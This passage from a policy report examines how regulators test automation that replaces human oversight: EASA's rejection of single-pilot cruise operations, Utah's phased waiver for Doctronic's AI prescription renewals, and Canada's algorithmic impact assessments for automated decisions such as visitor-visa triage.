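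Suppose the cruise lasts ten hours. With two pilots always at the controls, the crew works 20 pilot-hours, so three pilots can each rest for 3 hours 20 minutes. With one pilot at the controls, the crew works only ten pilot-hours. Two pilots could then each have five hours away from the controls, though they would spend part of that time waking up and being briefed. On paper, they get more rest than a crew of three, and the airline needs one fewer pilot. The automation target is therefore to do without a second pilot at the controls for those ten hours.

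### The two-pilot rule and the test for changing it

According to EASA, EU rules require two pilots at the controls of all commercial jets and of other commercial aeroplanes with more than nine passenger seats. One reason is the number of lives at stake. *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) notes that a large airliner can carry ten to a hundred times as many passengers as the small aeroplanes that one pilot may fly.

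Pilots already fly alone for short periods, while a colleague visits the toilet or takes a "controlled rest" of up to 45 minutes. Supporters of the proposal can cite this as precedent, but the planned breaks are about three times as long, and the airline would rely on them to staff the flight.

In December 2023, EASA began work on rules that would allow one pilot to fly alone during the cruise. EASA's *Introduction of extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO)* required these flights to be at least as safe as today's two-pilot flights. Under this equivalent-safety test, those who want the change must prove their case, so the two-pilot rule stays if the evidence is inconclusive.

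The test applies to the overall level of safety, so a manufacturer may offset a weakness in one situation with an improvement in another. For example, an aircraft that descends automatically when the cabin loses pressure might make up for some of the risk of having only one pilot awake. To use that argument, the manufacturer would have to estimate how often each emergency happens and how much better or worse a lone pilot would handle it.

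A large trial like the Swedish one in breast screening could not easily provide this evidence, because the emergencies are too rare. American scheduled airlines recorded only 51 cases of pilot incapacitation in the 1980s. A trial of several thousand flights would probably include none, and regulators could hardly allow passengers on those flights before they had good reason to think them safe. The researchers instead had to examine what the second pilot contributes and whether anything could replace it.

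### How the researchers compared one pilot with two

*Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) presents the results of a study led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, with the German Aerospace Centre among its partners. The researchers first described how two pilots handle a flight today, in scenarios ranging from a routine radio call to a fuel leak or a hijacking. They then asked what would change in each scenario if one pilot were asleep.

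The researchers reviewed earlier studies, interviewed people in the industry and surveyed pilots, about 6,300 of whom responded. They also ran two experiments. One used an Airbus A320 simulator to examine fatigue, boredom and the effects of waking up. The other used an A350 simulator to test normal flight and emergencies with one pilot at the controls.

Some results favoured the manufacturers. In the A320 simulator, the lone pilots rated their workload during the cruise as comfortable or lower, and planned handovers caused no particular problems. However, few pilots took part, and even if 20 crews all handled an emergency correctly, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%. Experiments of this size cannot prove that one pilot is as safe as two, although they can reveal a problem.

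The manufacturers had also not given the researchers details of some systems meant to support the lone pilot, such as those for detecting illness or briefing a pilot who has just woken up. The study, which used the current cockpit design as its reference, therefore could not show how well a future cockpit would work. EASA concluded from the study that equivalent safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". That conclusion is weaker than a finding that the proposal is unsafe, but it meant the proposal failed the test.

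### A colleague who needs 35 minutes to wake up

People think less clearly just after waking, a state called sleep inertia. Earlier research suggests it can last up to 35 minutes. An airliner at a typical cruising speed covers about 500 kilometres in that time.

In the A320 experiment, crews whose rest was interrupted handled an engine fire as well as crews whose rest was not, and the experiment found no effect of sleep inertia on their performance. But the second pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire started, though for less than three minutes, so the experiment did not test a fire that starts while that pilot is asleep. Crews also said it was hard to work as a team again after an interrupted rest.

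The test procedure barred the woken pilot from acting or taking part in decisions for 15 minutes. Most participants in the emergency experiments struggled to follow this rule, and they thought it especially unrealistic when the woken pilot was the captain. People also judge their own sleep inertia poorly, so a captain may take charge too early while feeling alert.

Some emergencies require a response in less than a minute. If an aircraft suddenly loses cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, people typically have 15 to 30 seconds before they can no longer act usefully. A sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand what was happening and put on an oxygen mask in that time. Rutten and colleagues could not say whether this was feasible.

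### Ninety seconds to notice that a pilot is ill

In a 1971 simulation of subtle incapacitation, the other pilot took 90 seconds on average, and between 30 seconds and four minutes, to notice that something was wrong. The researchers used this as the standard for any replacement for the second pilot, which gives engineers a target, although an old one.

None of the detection systems identified was as good as a second pilot. Eye-tracking cameras can detect drowsiness, but sunglasses or changing light may interfere with them. Sensors worn on the body are more intrusive, and pilots would probably refuse to wear them. Software could check for unusual control inputs, but a pilot in cruise may have no reason to touch the controls for long periods. A device that prompts the pilot to respond at intervals, like those in trains, might interrupt other tasks.

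Cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes. If the pilot fell ill at a random moment, the next check would come an average of seven and a half minutes later, five times the 90-second benchmark. A flight attendant might also miss subtle signs of confusion, and many cargo flights have no cabin crew.

Complete collapse is rare, but pilots in the survey reported noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours, or once in every 50 ten-hour flights. This figure is rough because the survey did not define "subtle incapacitation" and the answers probably include severe tiredness. It still suggests that a system that detects only unconsciousness would miss most of the problems a colleague notices.

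Rutten and colleagues also cite American accident data for 1980 to 1989. The second pilot saved the aircraft in all 51 airline cases of pilot incapacitation. In charter and similar flights, 32 incapacitations led to 32 deaths, all on flights with a single pilot. This comparison exaggerates the danger of the manufacturers' proposal, which would keep a second pilot on board, though asleep.

Fatigue is an argument for both sides. In the A320 experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue while one pilot was flying alone, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. In a 2026 survey of 7,200 European pilots by the European Cockpit Association, a pilots' union body, 76.8% reported at least one such "microsleep" while operating an aircraft in the previous four weeks (AVweb, *Survey Finds Widespread Fatigue Among European Airline Pilots*, 2026). Tired pilots may have been more likely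 to answer, which would inflate the figure. But if it is even roughly right, having two pilots in the cockpit does not guarantee that both are awake, and more chances to sleep could help. However, if the only pilot on duty falls asleep, nobody else is there to notice.

### The wrong airport

Pilots constantly check each other's settings and decisions. In one of the A350 scenarios, a passenger fell seriously ill and the lone pilot had to decide where to land. One pilot chose the wrong diversion airport, and the mistake became clear only after the second pilot returned and the two worked through the decision together.

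This error shows how long a mistake can last when the person who would catch it is asleep. One error doesn't show how often lone pilots make such mistakes, and two pilots can also choose badly. Pilots who ended their colleague's rest early, as soon as they expected the medical problem to get worse, had a lower workload than those who waited. A lone pilot therefore has to recognise a difficult situation before it becomes too difficult, without anyone to ask.

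Software can check that a pilot has done some predictable tasks correctly, such as entering a value, but Rutten and colleagues found no technical or procedural substitute for the full range of checks a second pilot provides.

The second pilot also lets the first leave the seat. Healthy pilots go to the toilet a little more than every two hours on average, about as often as the planned breaks would allow. A lone pilot would have to stay strapped in between breaks, in case of turbulence. If the pilot cannot wait until the resting colleague is fully awake, nobody fit to fly is at the controls.

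### Savings that depended on a second rule

The researchers examined each category of an airline's costs and expected almost none to fall. Airlines would have to pay for new procedures and training. Manufacturers would have to pay to develop systems that detect illness, reduce the workload and keep the aircraft safe if the pilot collapsed. The researchers did not estimate these costs in euros.

The researchers expected no economic benefit because they assumed that limits on flight and duty time would stay the same. Airlines would still have to add a third pilot after a certain number of hours, even if the law let one pilot fly alone. Airlines might save money if regulators also let two pilots work longer duties, but the researchers found no sign of such a plan.

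This assumption seems inconsistent with the proposal, which Ferraiuolo (2025), in *Final Report on Stakeholder Engagement*, describes as a way to make longer flights possible with a crew of two. The business case therefore needed two legal changes, one to let a pilot fly alone while the other slept and another to let that sleep justify a longer duty period. With only the first change, airlines would have had the costs and hardly any of the savings.

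### Manufacturers and pilots

The manufacturers argue that current aircraft are automated enough for one pilot to manage long stretches of cruise, and that better systems, new procedures and training can cover the rest. They can fairly object that the study judged their proposal without the equipment meant to make it safe. But they could have answered many of the researchers' questions by supplying the missing details. A regulator cannot give credit for a system if only the company can assess its performance.

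In early 2023, before the study was finished, the North American pilots' union ALPA joined the European Cockpit Association and the international pilots' federation IFALPA to oppose the change, according to ALPA's *European Regulators Prepare for Reduced Crew Operations* (2024). In Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*, the pilots' side treats the study as scientific support for its concerns and warns against compromising safety for "commercial convenience".

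The unions have an interest in protecting jobs, and so do the manufacturers in selling aircraft. However, the researchers independently reached the unions' central conclusion that nothing yet replaces the second pilot's checks.

### From a staffing target to design requirements

The study's list of what the second pilot does is more useful to an engineer than the phrase "one pilot in cruise", which specifies how many people to remove but not what to build. Each item on the list can become a testable requirement.

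| What the second pilot does | What a replacement must do | What the study found |
|---|---|---|
| Notices illness, confusion or drowsiness | Detect them in about 90 seconds on average | No single instrument detects every kind |
| Takes over from an incapacitated colleague | Keep the aircraft safe until the sleeping pilot is fit to fly | Systems still need development |
| Checks decisions and settings | Catch mistakes at least as well as a colleague | Possible for some predictable tasks only |
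| Shares the work in an emergency | Keep the workload manageable for one person for up to 35 minutes | Not demonstrated |
| Remembers what has happened on the flight | Give the woken pilot a clear summary | Manufacturers gave no details |
| Lets the colleague leave the seat | Cover toilet breaks | Unresolved |

A project team should make such a list by watching people work and asking them about unusual days, because a job description leaves out much of what they do. The supermarket assistants who checked ages, for example, also watched for drunk customers. If a team lists only the official task, it may automate that task well and lose the other safeguards without noticing.

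The team then has to measure how well people perform each function. Otherwise it might demand perfection from the machine or accept a replacement much worse than the person. It should also check whether one fault could disable several replacements at once. For example, an electrical failure might disable both the autopilot and the system that monitors the pilot, while a second pilot could still fly by hand.

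Finally, the team can estimate the cost of meeting each requirement and compare the total with the savings on staff. If one essential function has no replacement, the team should keep a person for it, even if the software performs all the others well. In the cockpit, that person would have to be awake, which would remove most of the savings.

### Smart cockpits first

EASA had already become more cautious before the study was published. In January 2025 it postponed its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). After the study, it said that new "smart cockpit" functions, such as systems that reduce workload or monitor alertness, must first be shown to improve safety on normal flights with two pilots.

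An airline could stage the release by installing a pilot monitor, keeping both pilots at the controls and recording whether the system or the other pilot notices a problem first. If pilots do notice subtle incapacitation twice per 1,000 flight hours, 100,000 hours of flying would provide about 200 cases for comparison and a count of false alarms. Total collapses would still be too rare to study this way, so the airline would need simulators for those.

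By the end of October 2025, however, even the work on smart cockpit rules had stopped. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) lists the task as on hold and gives no new date, so 2030 is no longer a reliable forecast. EASA planned to finish fully revising its safety plan towards the end of 2026, which could change the task's status from 2027. ALPA's *RCO Update* (2025) warns that the pressure for smaller crews has not ended. EASA's separate work on rules for AI in aviation continues, and the first decisions are planned for 2027, but those rules alone will not allow an airline to remove a pilot.

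In September 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) applied the same safety test to much smaller aircraft. It announced the end of exemptions that let one pilot fly certain older Cessna Citation business jets designed for two. National Law Review's *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citation CE-500 Aircraft* (2026) reports that these jets had about twice the accident rate of comparable models approved for one pilot. The FAA also found falsified records and improper pilot checks, so some of the conditions meant to make the exemptions safe were not met in practice.

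Industry groups dispute the accident figures. AVweb's *Bedford Open to New Citation Single-Pilot Path* explains that the FAA compared accidents per aircraft, not per flight hour. If each of the older jets flew twice as many hours, the difference would disappear. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford is open to restoring single-pilot flights with extra training and modified aircraft, but only if they are at least as safe as two-pilot flights.

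If Airbus and other manufacturers prove new systems on two-pilot flights, airlines would have to buy the equipment years before they could reduce their crews, if they ever could. Dubois suggests in *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe* that without regulators' support, advanced automation projects such as Airbus's DragonFly may remain at the research stage for the coming years.

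## Prescription renewals in Utah: a temporary waiver of the law

EASA kept the two-pilot rule because nobody could show that one pilot was as safe. Utah instead waived a rule on prescriptions for a year so that a company, Doctronic, could try to gather evidence of safety. Doctronic's AI system renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions.

At launch, Doctronic charged $4 per renewal, a temporary fee that it said might fall, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. Its ordinary video visits with a doctor cost $39. If a doctor costs $150 an hour, $4 pays for 96 seconds, so the low price depends on keeping doctors out of most renewals. But Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that neither state nor federal law allows AI programs to handle prescriptions.

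### What Utah can waive

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office can sign a regulatory mitigation agreement, which the Utah Code (2024) defines as an agreement that lets a participant use AI despite a law or rule that might impede that use. The agency that regulates the participant's industry must also sign, which for Doctronic was the Division of Professional Licensing.

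Any person or organisation may apply if it has or wants customers in Utah, uses AI in its business and would benefit from the relief. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* describes what healthcare applicants must now provide. They first submit a proposal of 2 to 10 pages, then one of 20 to 50 pages or more on the product's clinical scope, technology, risks and planned rollout. Outside clinical and technical experts review the longer proposal. The office then tests the product, tries to make it fail, and reads the applicant's insurance policy and customer terms.

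On the application form in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products*, applicants are asked which Utah statutes are "causing friction" for their product. Because the relief covers only the rules that the agreement names, applicants have little reason to hide a legal obstacle, unlike the officials behind Robodebt.

The state can exempt a company from a rule, cap its penalties, give it time to fix a breach, or protect it from enforcement as long as it follows agreed standards. An agreement initially lasts up to 12 months. Doctronic's agreement allows one extension of up to 12 months, while the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* mentions up to two. The office can end an agreement at any time and for any reason.

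Doctronic and the state signed their contract in October 2025, although the published version is still titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026). The licensing division promises not to take action against the company for letting its AI renew prescriptions under the agreed terms. It also promises not to discipline doctors merely for being the named prescriber on these renewals, provided they do not deal with the patient directly. This second promise is hard to reconcile with the FAQ's assurance to patients that the licensing standards for the responsible professionals are "untouched".

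The waiver does not stop patients from suing, and it does not affect federal law. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, the Associated Press reports, but it could later decide to. Doctronic's business therefore also depends on the FDA not intervening, which Utah cannot guarantee.

### How a renewal works

A patient opens an account, proves their identity and photographs the label of their medicine. The system checks the prescription against records from Surescripts, a network that holds medication histories. The patient then answers questions about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests. If the answers fit its guidelines, the system renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It sends other cases to a doctor licensed in Utah. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system, and both they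 and patients can ask for a doctor's review.

The system may renew only about 190 common medicines. It may not start a new treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. After a limited number of renewals, the patient must see a clinician, in person or by video.

The Utah renewal system is mostly approve-only automation, but as in breast screening, the patient bears the risk of a wrong approval. For example, someone whose kidneys have weakened could receive another 90 days of a diabetes drug at a dose that no longer suits them.

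A doctor with the patient's full health record might notice the problem from a blood test, but the Surescripts record mainly shows which medicines pharmacies have dispensed. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) considered requiring access to the full record, or a free video visit for patients without one. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to accept one of these but not require it. A requirement could exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to help, since by one estimate 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider.

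The memo also argues that ordinary renewals often rely on little information. Doctors covering for a colleague may approve a queue of requests with limited review, and Utah pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's permission. Comparing the AI with actual practice is fair, because that is the care patients would otherwise get. But the memo concedes that missing records matter most in chronic disease, which Doctronic's patients have. It also says the drug list excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring, yet it proposes requiring current laboratory results for three blood thinners on the list.

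For those blood thinners, the office wanted questions about bleeding before every renewal, a doctor's visit at about day 90 and a doctor's review twice a year after that. It also wanted to remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heart rhythms. The state has since removed it, along with butalbital, a headache drug.

The doctor who first prescribed a medicine may not know that Doctronic has renewed it. The company leaves it to patients to tell their doctors, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), although it reports each renewal to Surescripts, where connected record systems can retrieve it.

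### The three phases

The agreement provides for a staged release in three phases.

| Phase | Patients in the original agreement | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase 2 as a check of 10% of cases, but the agreement requires doctors to review every decision in that phase and introduces sampling only in phase 3. The agreement sets no deadline for the phase 2 reviews. A deadline would be useful, because a doctor who finds a mistake within a week can still prevent the patient from taking most of a 90-day course.

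Accounts of the 250-case threshold also differ. Fierce Healthcare's January article, *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program*, refers to the first 250 refills, while Becker's refers to 250 in each class of medicine. The signed agreement set the threshold at 250 patients overall, but the state later changed it, and Becker's account is closer to the current rule. According to the FAQ, each group of medicines now advances separately after 250 prescriptions in that group, and only if the office approves.

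The new threshold is much safer. Under the old one, doctors could have reviewed mostly blood pressure tablets, and the system would then have renewed even blood thinners without prior review. The original drug list has at least nine classes, so if the state uses these as its groups, doctors will review at least 2,250 prescriptions in phase 1, and rarely requested groups may stay there for years. Even so, 250 renewals without a dangerous error are consistent with a true rate of dangerous errors of up to about 1.2%. That may be acceptable for allergy tablets but not for a drug that can cause serious bleeding.

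The agreement also sets no minimum standard for the results. It lists only what the company must measure, such as how often doctors agree with the AI. The company and the state can therefore look at the results and then decide that they are good enough. The Swedish breast screening researchers avoided this by setting their safety limits in advance.

Utah has been stricter with Nolla Health, whose AI prescribes acne creams and gels. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), Nolla needs at least 95% agreement with reviewing doctors and no missed "hard stops" (cases the software must hand to a doctor) to advance. Under the FAQ, a severe adverse event in such a pilot triggers a return to full review. Doctronic's agreement lets the state cancel the pilot but does not set out a return to full review as an intermediate step.

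The sampling in phase 3 can show whether the system is getting worse overall, but it is poor at finding rare errors. Suppose the system makes 10,000 renewals a month and ten are dangerous. A 5% sample has about a 40% chance of including at least one of them, and a 10% sample about 65%. The company would also need to track what happens to patients, for example by checking for hospital admissions.

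### Five months of results

In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a doctor. The first doctor to review a recommended renewal agreed 91% of the time and otherwise asked for more information, such as laboratory results. A second doctor then reviewed the cases where the first had asked for more information, which raised the share of recommended renewals approved by either doctor to 97%.

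Out of 1,000 requests, that makes 720 recommended renewals. The first doctor accepted about 655, the second accepted about 43 of the other 65, and neither accepted the remaining 22. Doctors considered about 87 of the 280 escalations overly cautious.

The 97% figure is biased in the system's favor, because a second opinion could only raise it. Nobody reported sending the 655 accepted renewals to another doctor, who might have objected to some of them. The choice of measure could also determine whether the pilot advances. Under Nolla's 95% rule, Doctronic would fail if only the first doctor's opinion counted, but pass if the second opinion were included.

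Some disagreement with the AI is normal, since doctors also disagree with each other. In the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, the office reported that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with one another. The rate at which doctors agree with each other is a fairer standard than 100%, but agreement is only an indirect measure of patients' health. The doctors judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so they could easily miss a problem the AI had failed to ask about.

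The sample was small, and the reviewers were doctors employed by Doctronic, which needs high agreement to move to the next phase, though they may still have been honest. Doctronic also supplied the analysis of the disagreements in the pilot's first months, which rated none above "minor-to-moderate risk".

Doctronic's proposal cited a study of 500 urgent-care cases in which its AI's treatment plan matched the doctor's 99.2% of the time. Both of the company's founders co-wrote the study. Planning treatment in urgent care is also a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a medicine for another three months.

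The evidence that patients benefit is even weaker. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefits. It included anecdotes about round-the-clock access and support in several languages, but most outcomes were to be measured in later phases.

The pilot could help patients. All but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in all or part of the county, according to Doctronic's proposal, and people who run out of medicine can become seriously ill. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that failure to take medicines causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting a prescription. But he included being unable to afford the medicine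 in that 30%, which faster renewals do not solve. To show a benefit, the pilot would have to find that its patients go without medicine less often than similar people who renew in the usual way.

### The medical board's objection

On 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, because a doctor has to reassess the dose, side effects, interactions with other drugs and whether the medicine still works. Without this reassessment, a patient could stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

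The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) explained that doctors were still approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, and that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch. The department offered to share data and consult the board on future proposals. The office and the board have since set up a joint working group.

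The state had a good reason not to suspend phase 1, since a doctor could still stop a bad renewal. But that reason does not apply to phase 2, and the board objected to renewals without a doctor. The state could also have avoided much of the dispute by asking the board earlier. Doctronic had promised in its proposal to share its results with the board, so the state should have expected the board to be interested.

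John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, raised a broader objection, telling Fortune (2026) that medicine also requires "judgment, context, and accountability". The questions about side effects and interactions are an attempt to reproduce some of that judgement, but accountability is harder to reproduce with software.

### Liability and a widening scope

Doctronic has malpractice insurance for the AI, and the agreement preserves patients' right to sue. But the company's public terms of service stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In its May memo, the office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for the pilot's renewals. It later told the board that it was updating the terms to clarify liability.

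Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not decided whether the company behind the AI has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription. A harmed patient may therefore have to bring the first such case. In TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, Mello also warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor changes an accepted tool without the scrutiny the tool first faced. Utah has since listed Mello as a member of its healthcare AI advisory group.

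The scope is growing. Doctronic hopes to add medicines, possibly including injectable diabetes drugs, once it has shown that the system is safe. The state has approved a similar pilot for psychiatric medicines, run by Legion Health. In October 2026 the state announced three more pilots, including Nolla's, which also covers first-time prescriptions. It had also asked the medical board to help evaluate about 40 new proposals.

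Each new pilot needs its own agreement, though, so this has not so far been the unsupervised growth that Mello described. The state also seems to have learned from the dispute. Nolla met the medical board before approval, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee its prescription reviews, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). A new general renewal pilot by August AI has outside evaluation, clearer liability terms and better links to health records, according to FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. The greater risk is that the state approves new uses before it knows whether the first one worked.

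### Where the pilot stood in late 2026

In August 2026, Fierce Healthcare reported that Doctronic was still in phase 1 and that the state had started an independent review. On 24 October, when the agreement's first 12 months ended, the state's FAQ contained no results from that review and no report of any group of medicines reaching phase 2. According to the FAQ, any continuation was a decision the office "has to make". The FAQ listed no such decision, so it is unclear whether Doctronic's waiver still applies.

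In the first year, nobody published evidence on renewals that reached a pharmacy before a doctor had seen them. The waiver period began when the agreement was signed, but the service didn't start until December, so the company used more than a month of the waiver on preparation. A business case based on automatic renewals within the year would have been wrong, even though the pilot had no serious problems.

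### What if full review never ends?

Suppose a company like Doctronic receives 100,000 renewal requests a year and charges $4 for each, earning $400,000 in revenue. Its software recommends renewal in 72% of cases, as in Utah, and escalates the rest to a doctor. A doctor who costs $150 an hour needs three minutes to check a recommended renewal and six minutes to handle an escalated case. Patients pay nothing extra for escalation.

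| Design | Checking recommended renewals | Handling escalated cases | Doctors' cost per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phases 1 and 2, full review | $540,000 | $420,000 | $9.60 |
| Phase 3, 10% sample | $54,000 | $420,000 | $4.74 |
| Phase 3 without the overcautious escalations | $61,000 | $290,000 | $3.50 |

Phase 2 gives patients a faster answer but doesn't save doctors any time, because they review the same cases later. The company saves money only in phase 3, and even then the $4 fee does not cover the cost of the doctors unless the software escalates fewer cases. In this example, escalating fewer cases would gain the company about $124,000 a year, although according to the FAQ, agreements are written so that a company "gains nothing by escalating less". The state should therefore require separate evidence before Doctronic makes its system less cautious, even though doctors judged 31%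 of its escalations unnecessary.

If the state never allowed phase 3, the company could still have a useful product with a doctor reviewing every renewal, but it could not charge only $4. It would have to charge at least $9.60, plus the cost of software, identity checks and insurance. At $15, a renewal would still cost less than half as much as Doctronic's $39 video visit.

The company can easily afford full review during the pilot. It would need about 3,100 requests to produce 2,250 recommended renewals for review, and would lose about $17,500 on doctors' time. But if it grows to 100,000 requests a year at the pilot price while still in phase 1, it would lose $560,000 a year before any other costs. Its business case should either include a price that covers permanent review or limit the number of patients until the state approves less review.

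### When a waiver makes sense

Prescription renewals suit a waiver better than most of the earlier cases. The task is narrow, the patient has already taken the medicine, and a pharmacist still handles the order. Requests are also common enough to provide evidence quickly, unlike cockpit emergencies. Utah's office is sensibly less willing to allow a pilot program when a wrong answer could cause more serious harm or harm that is harder to undo. By that standard, it makes sense to start with allergy tablets rather than blood thinners.

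A waiver helps little if the main obstacle is a law that the authority cannot set aside. Arizona, Texas and Delaware have also created sandboxes, but a state sandbox cannot waive federal rules. In September 2025, Senator Ted Cruz proposed a federal sandbox with waivers of up to ten years, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. Waivers that long would give companies more certainty but less reason to produce evidence in the first year.

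Even if the pilot succeeds, the old rule applies again when Utah's waiver ends, unless the legislature or the regulator changes it. A company should therefore seek a waiver to find out whether its system is safe, and plan for what it will do if the results come late or the law stays the same. For Doctronic, that means keeping enough doctors to review every renewal and warning patients before the service stops so that nobody runs out of medicine.

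On the evidence published so far, Utah was right to allow phase 1 but should not yet move any group of medicines to phase 2. It first needs the results of the independent review and a pass mark for each group, set before anyone sees that group's results. The pass mark should cap the number of renewals that doctors would have stopped as unsafe, because the overall agreement rate can be high even when a few renewals are dangerous.

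## Deciding before development: Canada's rule and a general procedure

Utah let Doctronic start before anyone had decided which results would justify less review. Canada's federal government requires its departments to settle part of that question earlier. Under the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a department assesses a system's likely impact at the start of design, and that assessment determines whether the system may make decisions without human involvement.

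The directive covers decisions about individuals and businesses, such as who gets a visa or a benefit. It applies even where an officer makes the final decision, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, so a department cannot avoid the assessment by adding a person to approve the result. The government introduced the directive in 2019 and amended it on 24 June 2025, partly to make senior officials more accountable, according to the Secretariat's *Progress on AI in government*. Existing systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply, according to *SCITUS* (2026), a proposed framework for managing AI risk in Canada.

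### How the answers produce a level

The assessment is an online questionnaire with 65 questions about risks and 41 about safeguards. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* tells departments to complete it at the start of the design phase and again before they put the system into use, to check that the answers match what they built, and then to publish the second version. Departments must also consult their lawyers before they develop or buy anything. One question asks whether the project needs new legal authority. The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended a similar check for Australia.

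The risk answers can add up to 169 points. The department's share of that maximum gives one of four levels.

| Level | Score | Likely impact | Who may make the final decision | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none, easily reversed | Software | Assistant deputy minister |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, probably reversible | Software | Assistant deputy minister |
| III | 51–75% | High, difficult to reverse | A person | The department's top official |
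| IV | 76–100% | Very high, irreversible | A person | Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

The last two columns follow the draft of the 2025 amendments in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). The 2023 version, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, divided decisions between software and people in the same way but required no special approval at levels I and II. Under the draft, people still check the quality of a level I or II system and can override it.

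Good safeguards can lower a system's level. If a department earns at least 80% of the safeguard points, the tool deducts 15% from the system's risk score. A system with 95 risk points scores 56% and falls in level III. After the deduction it scores 48%, which is level II, so software may decide alone. This is reasonable if the safeguards prevent harm, but a department also earns points for consulting people, which may not prevent any errors.

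The scoring has other weaknesses. Under the instructions, a department that doesn't know an answer should choose the option with the lowest score, so it can reach a lower level by knowing less about its system. A cautious team would assume the worst until it found out. The questions about data carry slightly more weight (55 points) than those about the impact on people (52 points). A system with the maximum points for impact and type of decision, but none elsewhere, would score only 36%. A real system with such severe effects would almost certainly score points elsewhere, but a department still shouldn't treat a level II result as proof that software can safely decide alone.

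### Visitor visas: software approves, officers refuse

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) has used software to sort visitor visa applications from China and India since 2018. In January 2022, it extended this to all visitor visa applications from abroad (IRCC, 2022).

The software applies if-then rules. Officers wrote some, and machine learning derived others from past decisions. If an application counts as routine, for example because Canada has approved the same person for a visit in the past ten years, the software approves the applicant's eligibility. An officer then does the security and criminal checks and decides whether to grant the visa. IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* explains that the officer can overturn the software's approval at this stage. If the application isn't routine, an officer assesses all of it. The software cannot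 refuse anyone or recommend a refusal.

IRCC assessed the system at level II, where the directive lets software make final decisions, so the department chose more human involvement than it had to. It automates more in other programmes. According to IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department*, software can completely approve applications for the electronic travel authorization, which most visitors who don't need a visa must get before flying to Canada. Canada's immigration act expressly allows automated systems to make decisions, according to IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the minister. Trelleborg had no such provision for its benefit decisions.

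IRCC's main published result is that it can assess eligibility 87% faster on routine files (*Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications*, 2022). The department spent about C$15 million on advanced analytics over five years, including work on other programmes.

The 87% applies to one part of the work on one group of applications. Suppose it means 87% less time spent on eligibility, half the applications are routine, and eligibility takes half of an officer's time on each application. The department would then save about 22% of its officers' time. A business case that used 87% as its automation target would overstate the saving by a factor of about four.

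### Does sorting influence the officers?

Critics worry most about the applications that the software does not approve. Meurrens Law's *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration* describes an early version of the software that sorted applications into low, medium and high risk, and suggests that knowing the category might sway an officer. In New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, the immigration lawyer Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed argues that officers are more likely to look for reasons to refuse a file once it is flagged as high-risk.

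*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports that, according to IRCC's assessment, officers do not learn the sorting rules or see the system's analysis. The department also trains officers not to treat the lack of an automatic approval as a reason to refuse.

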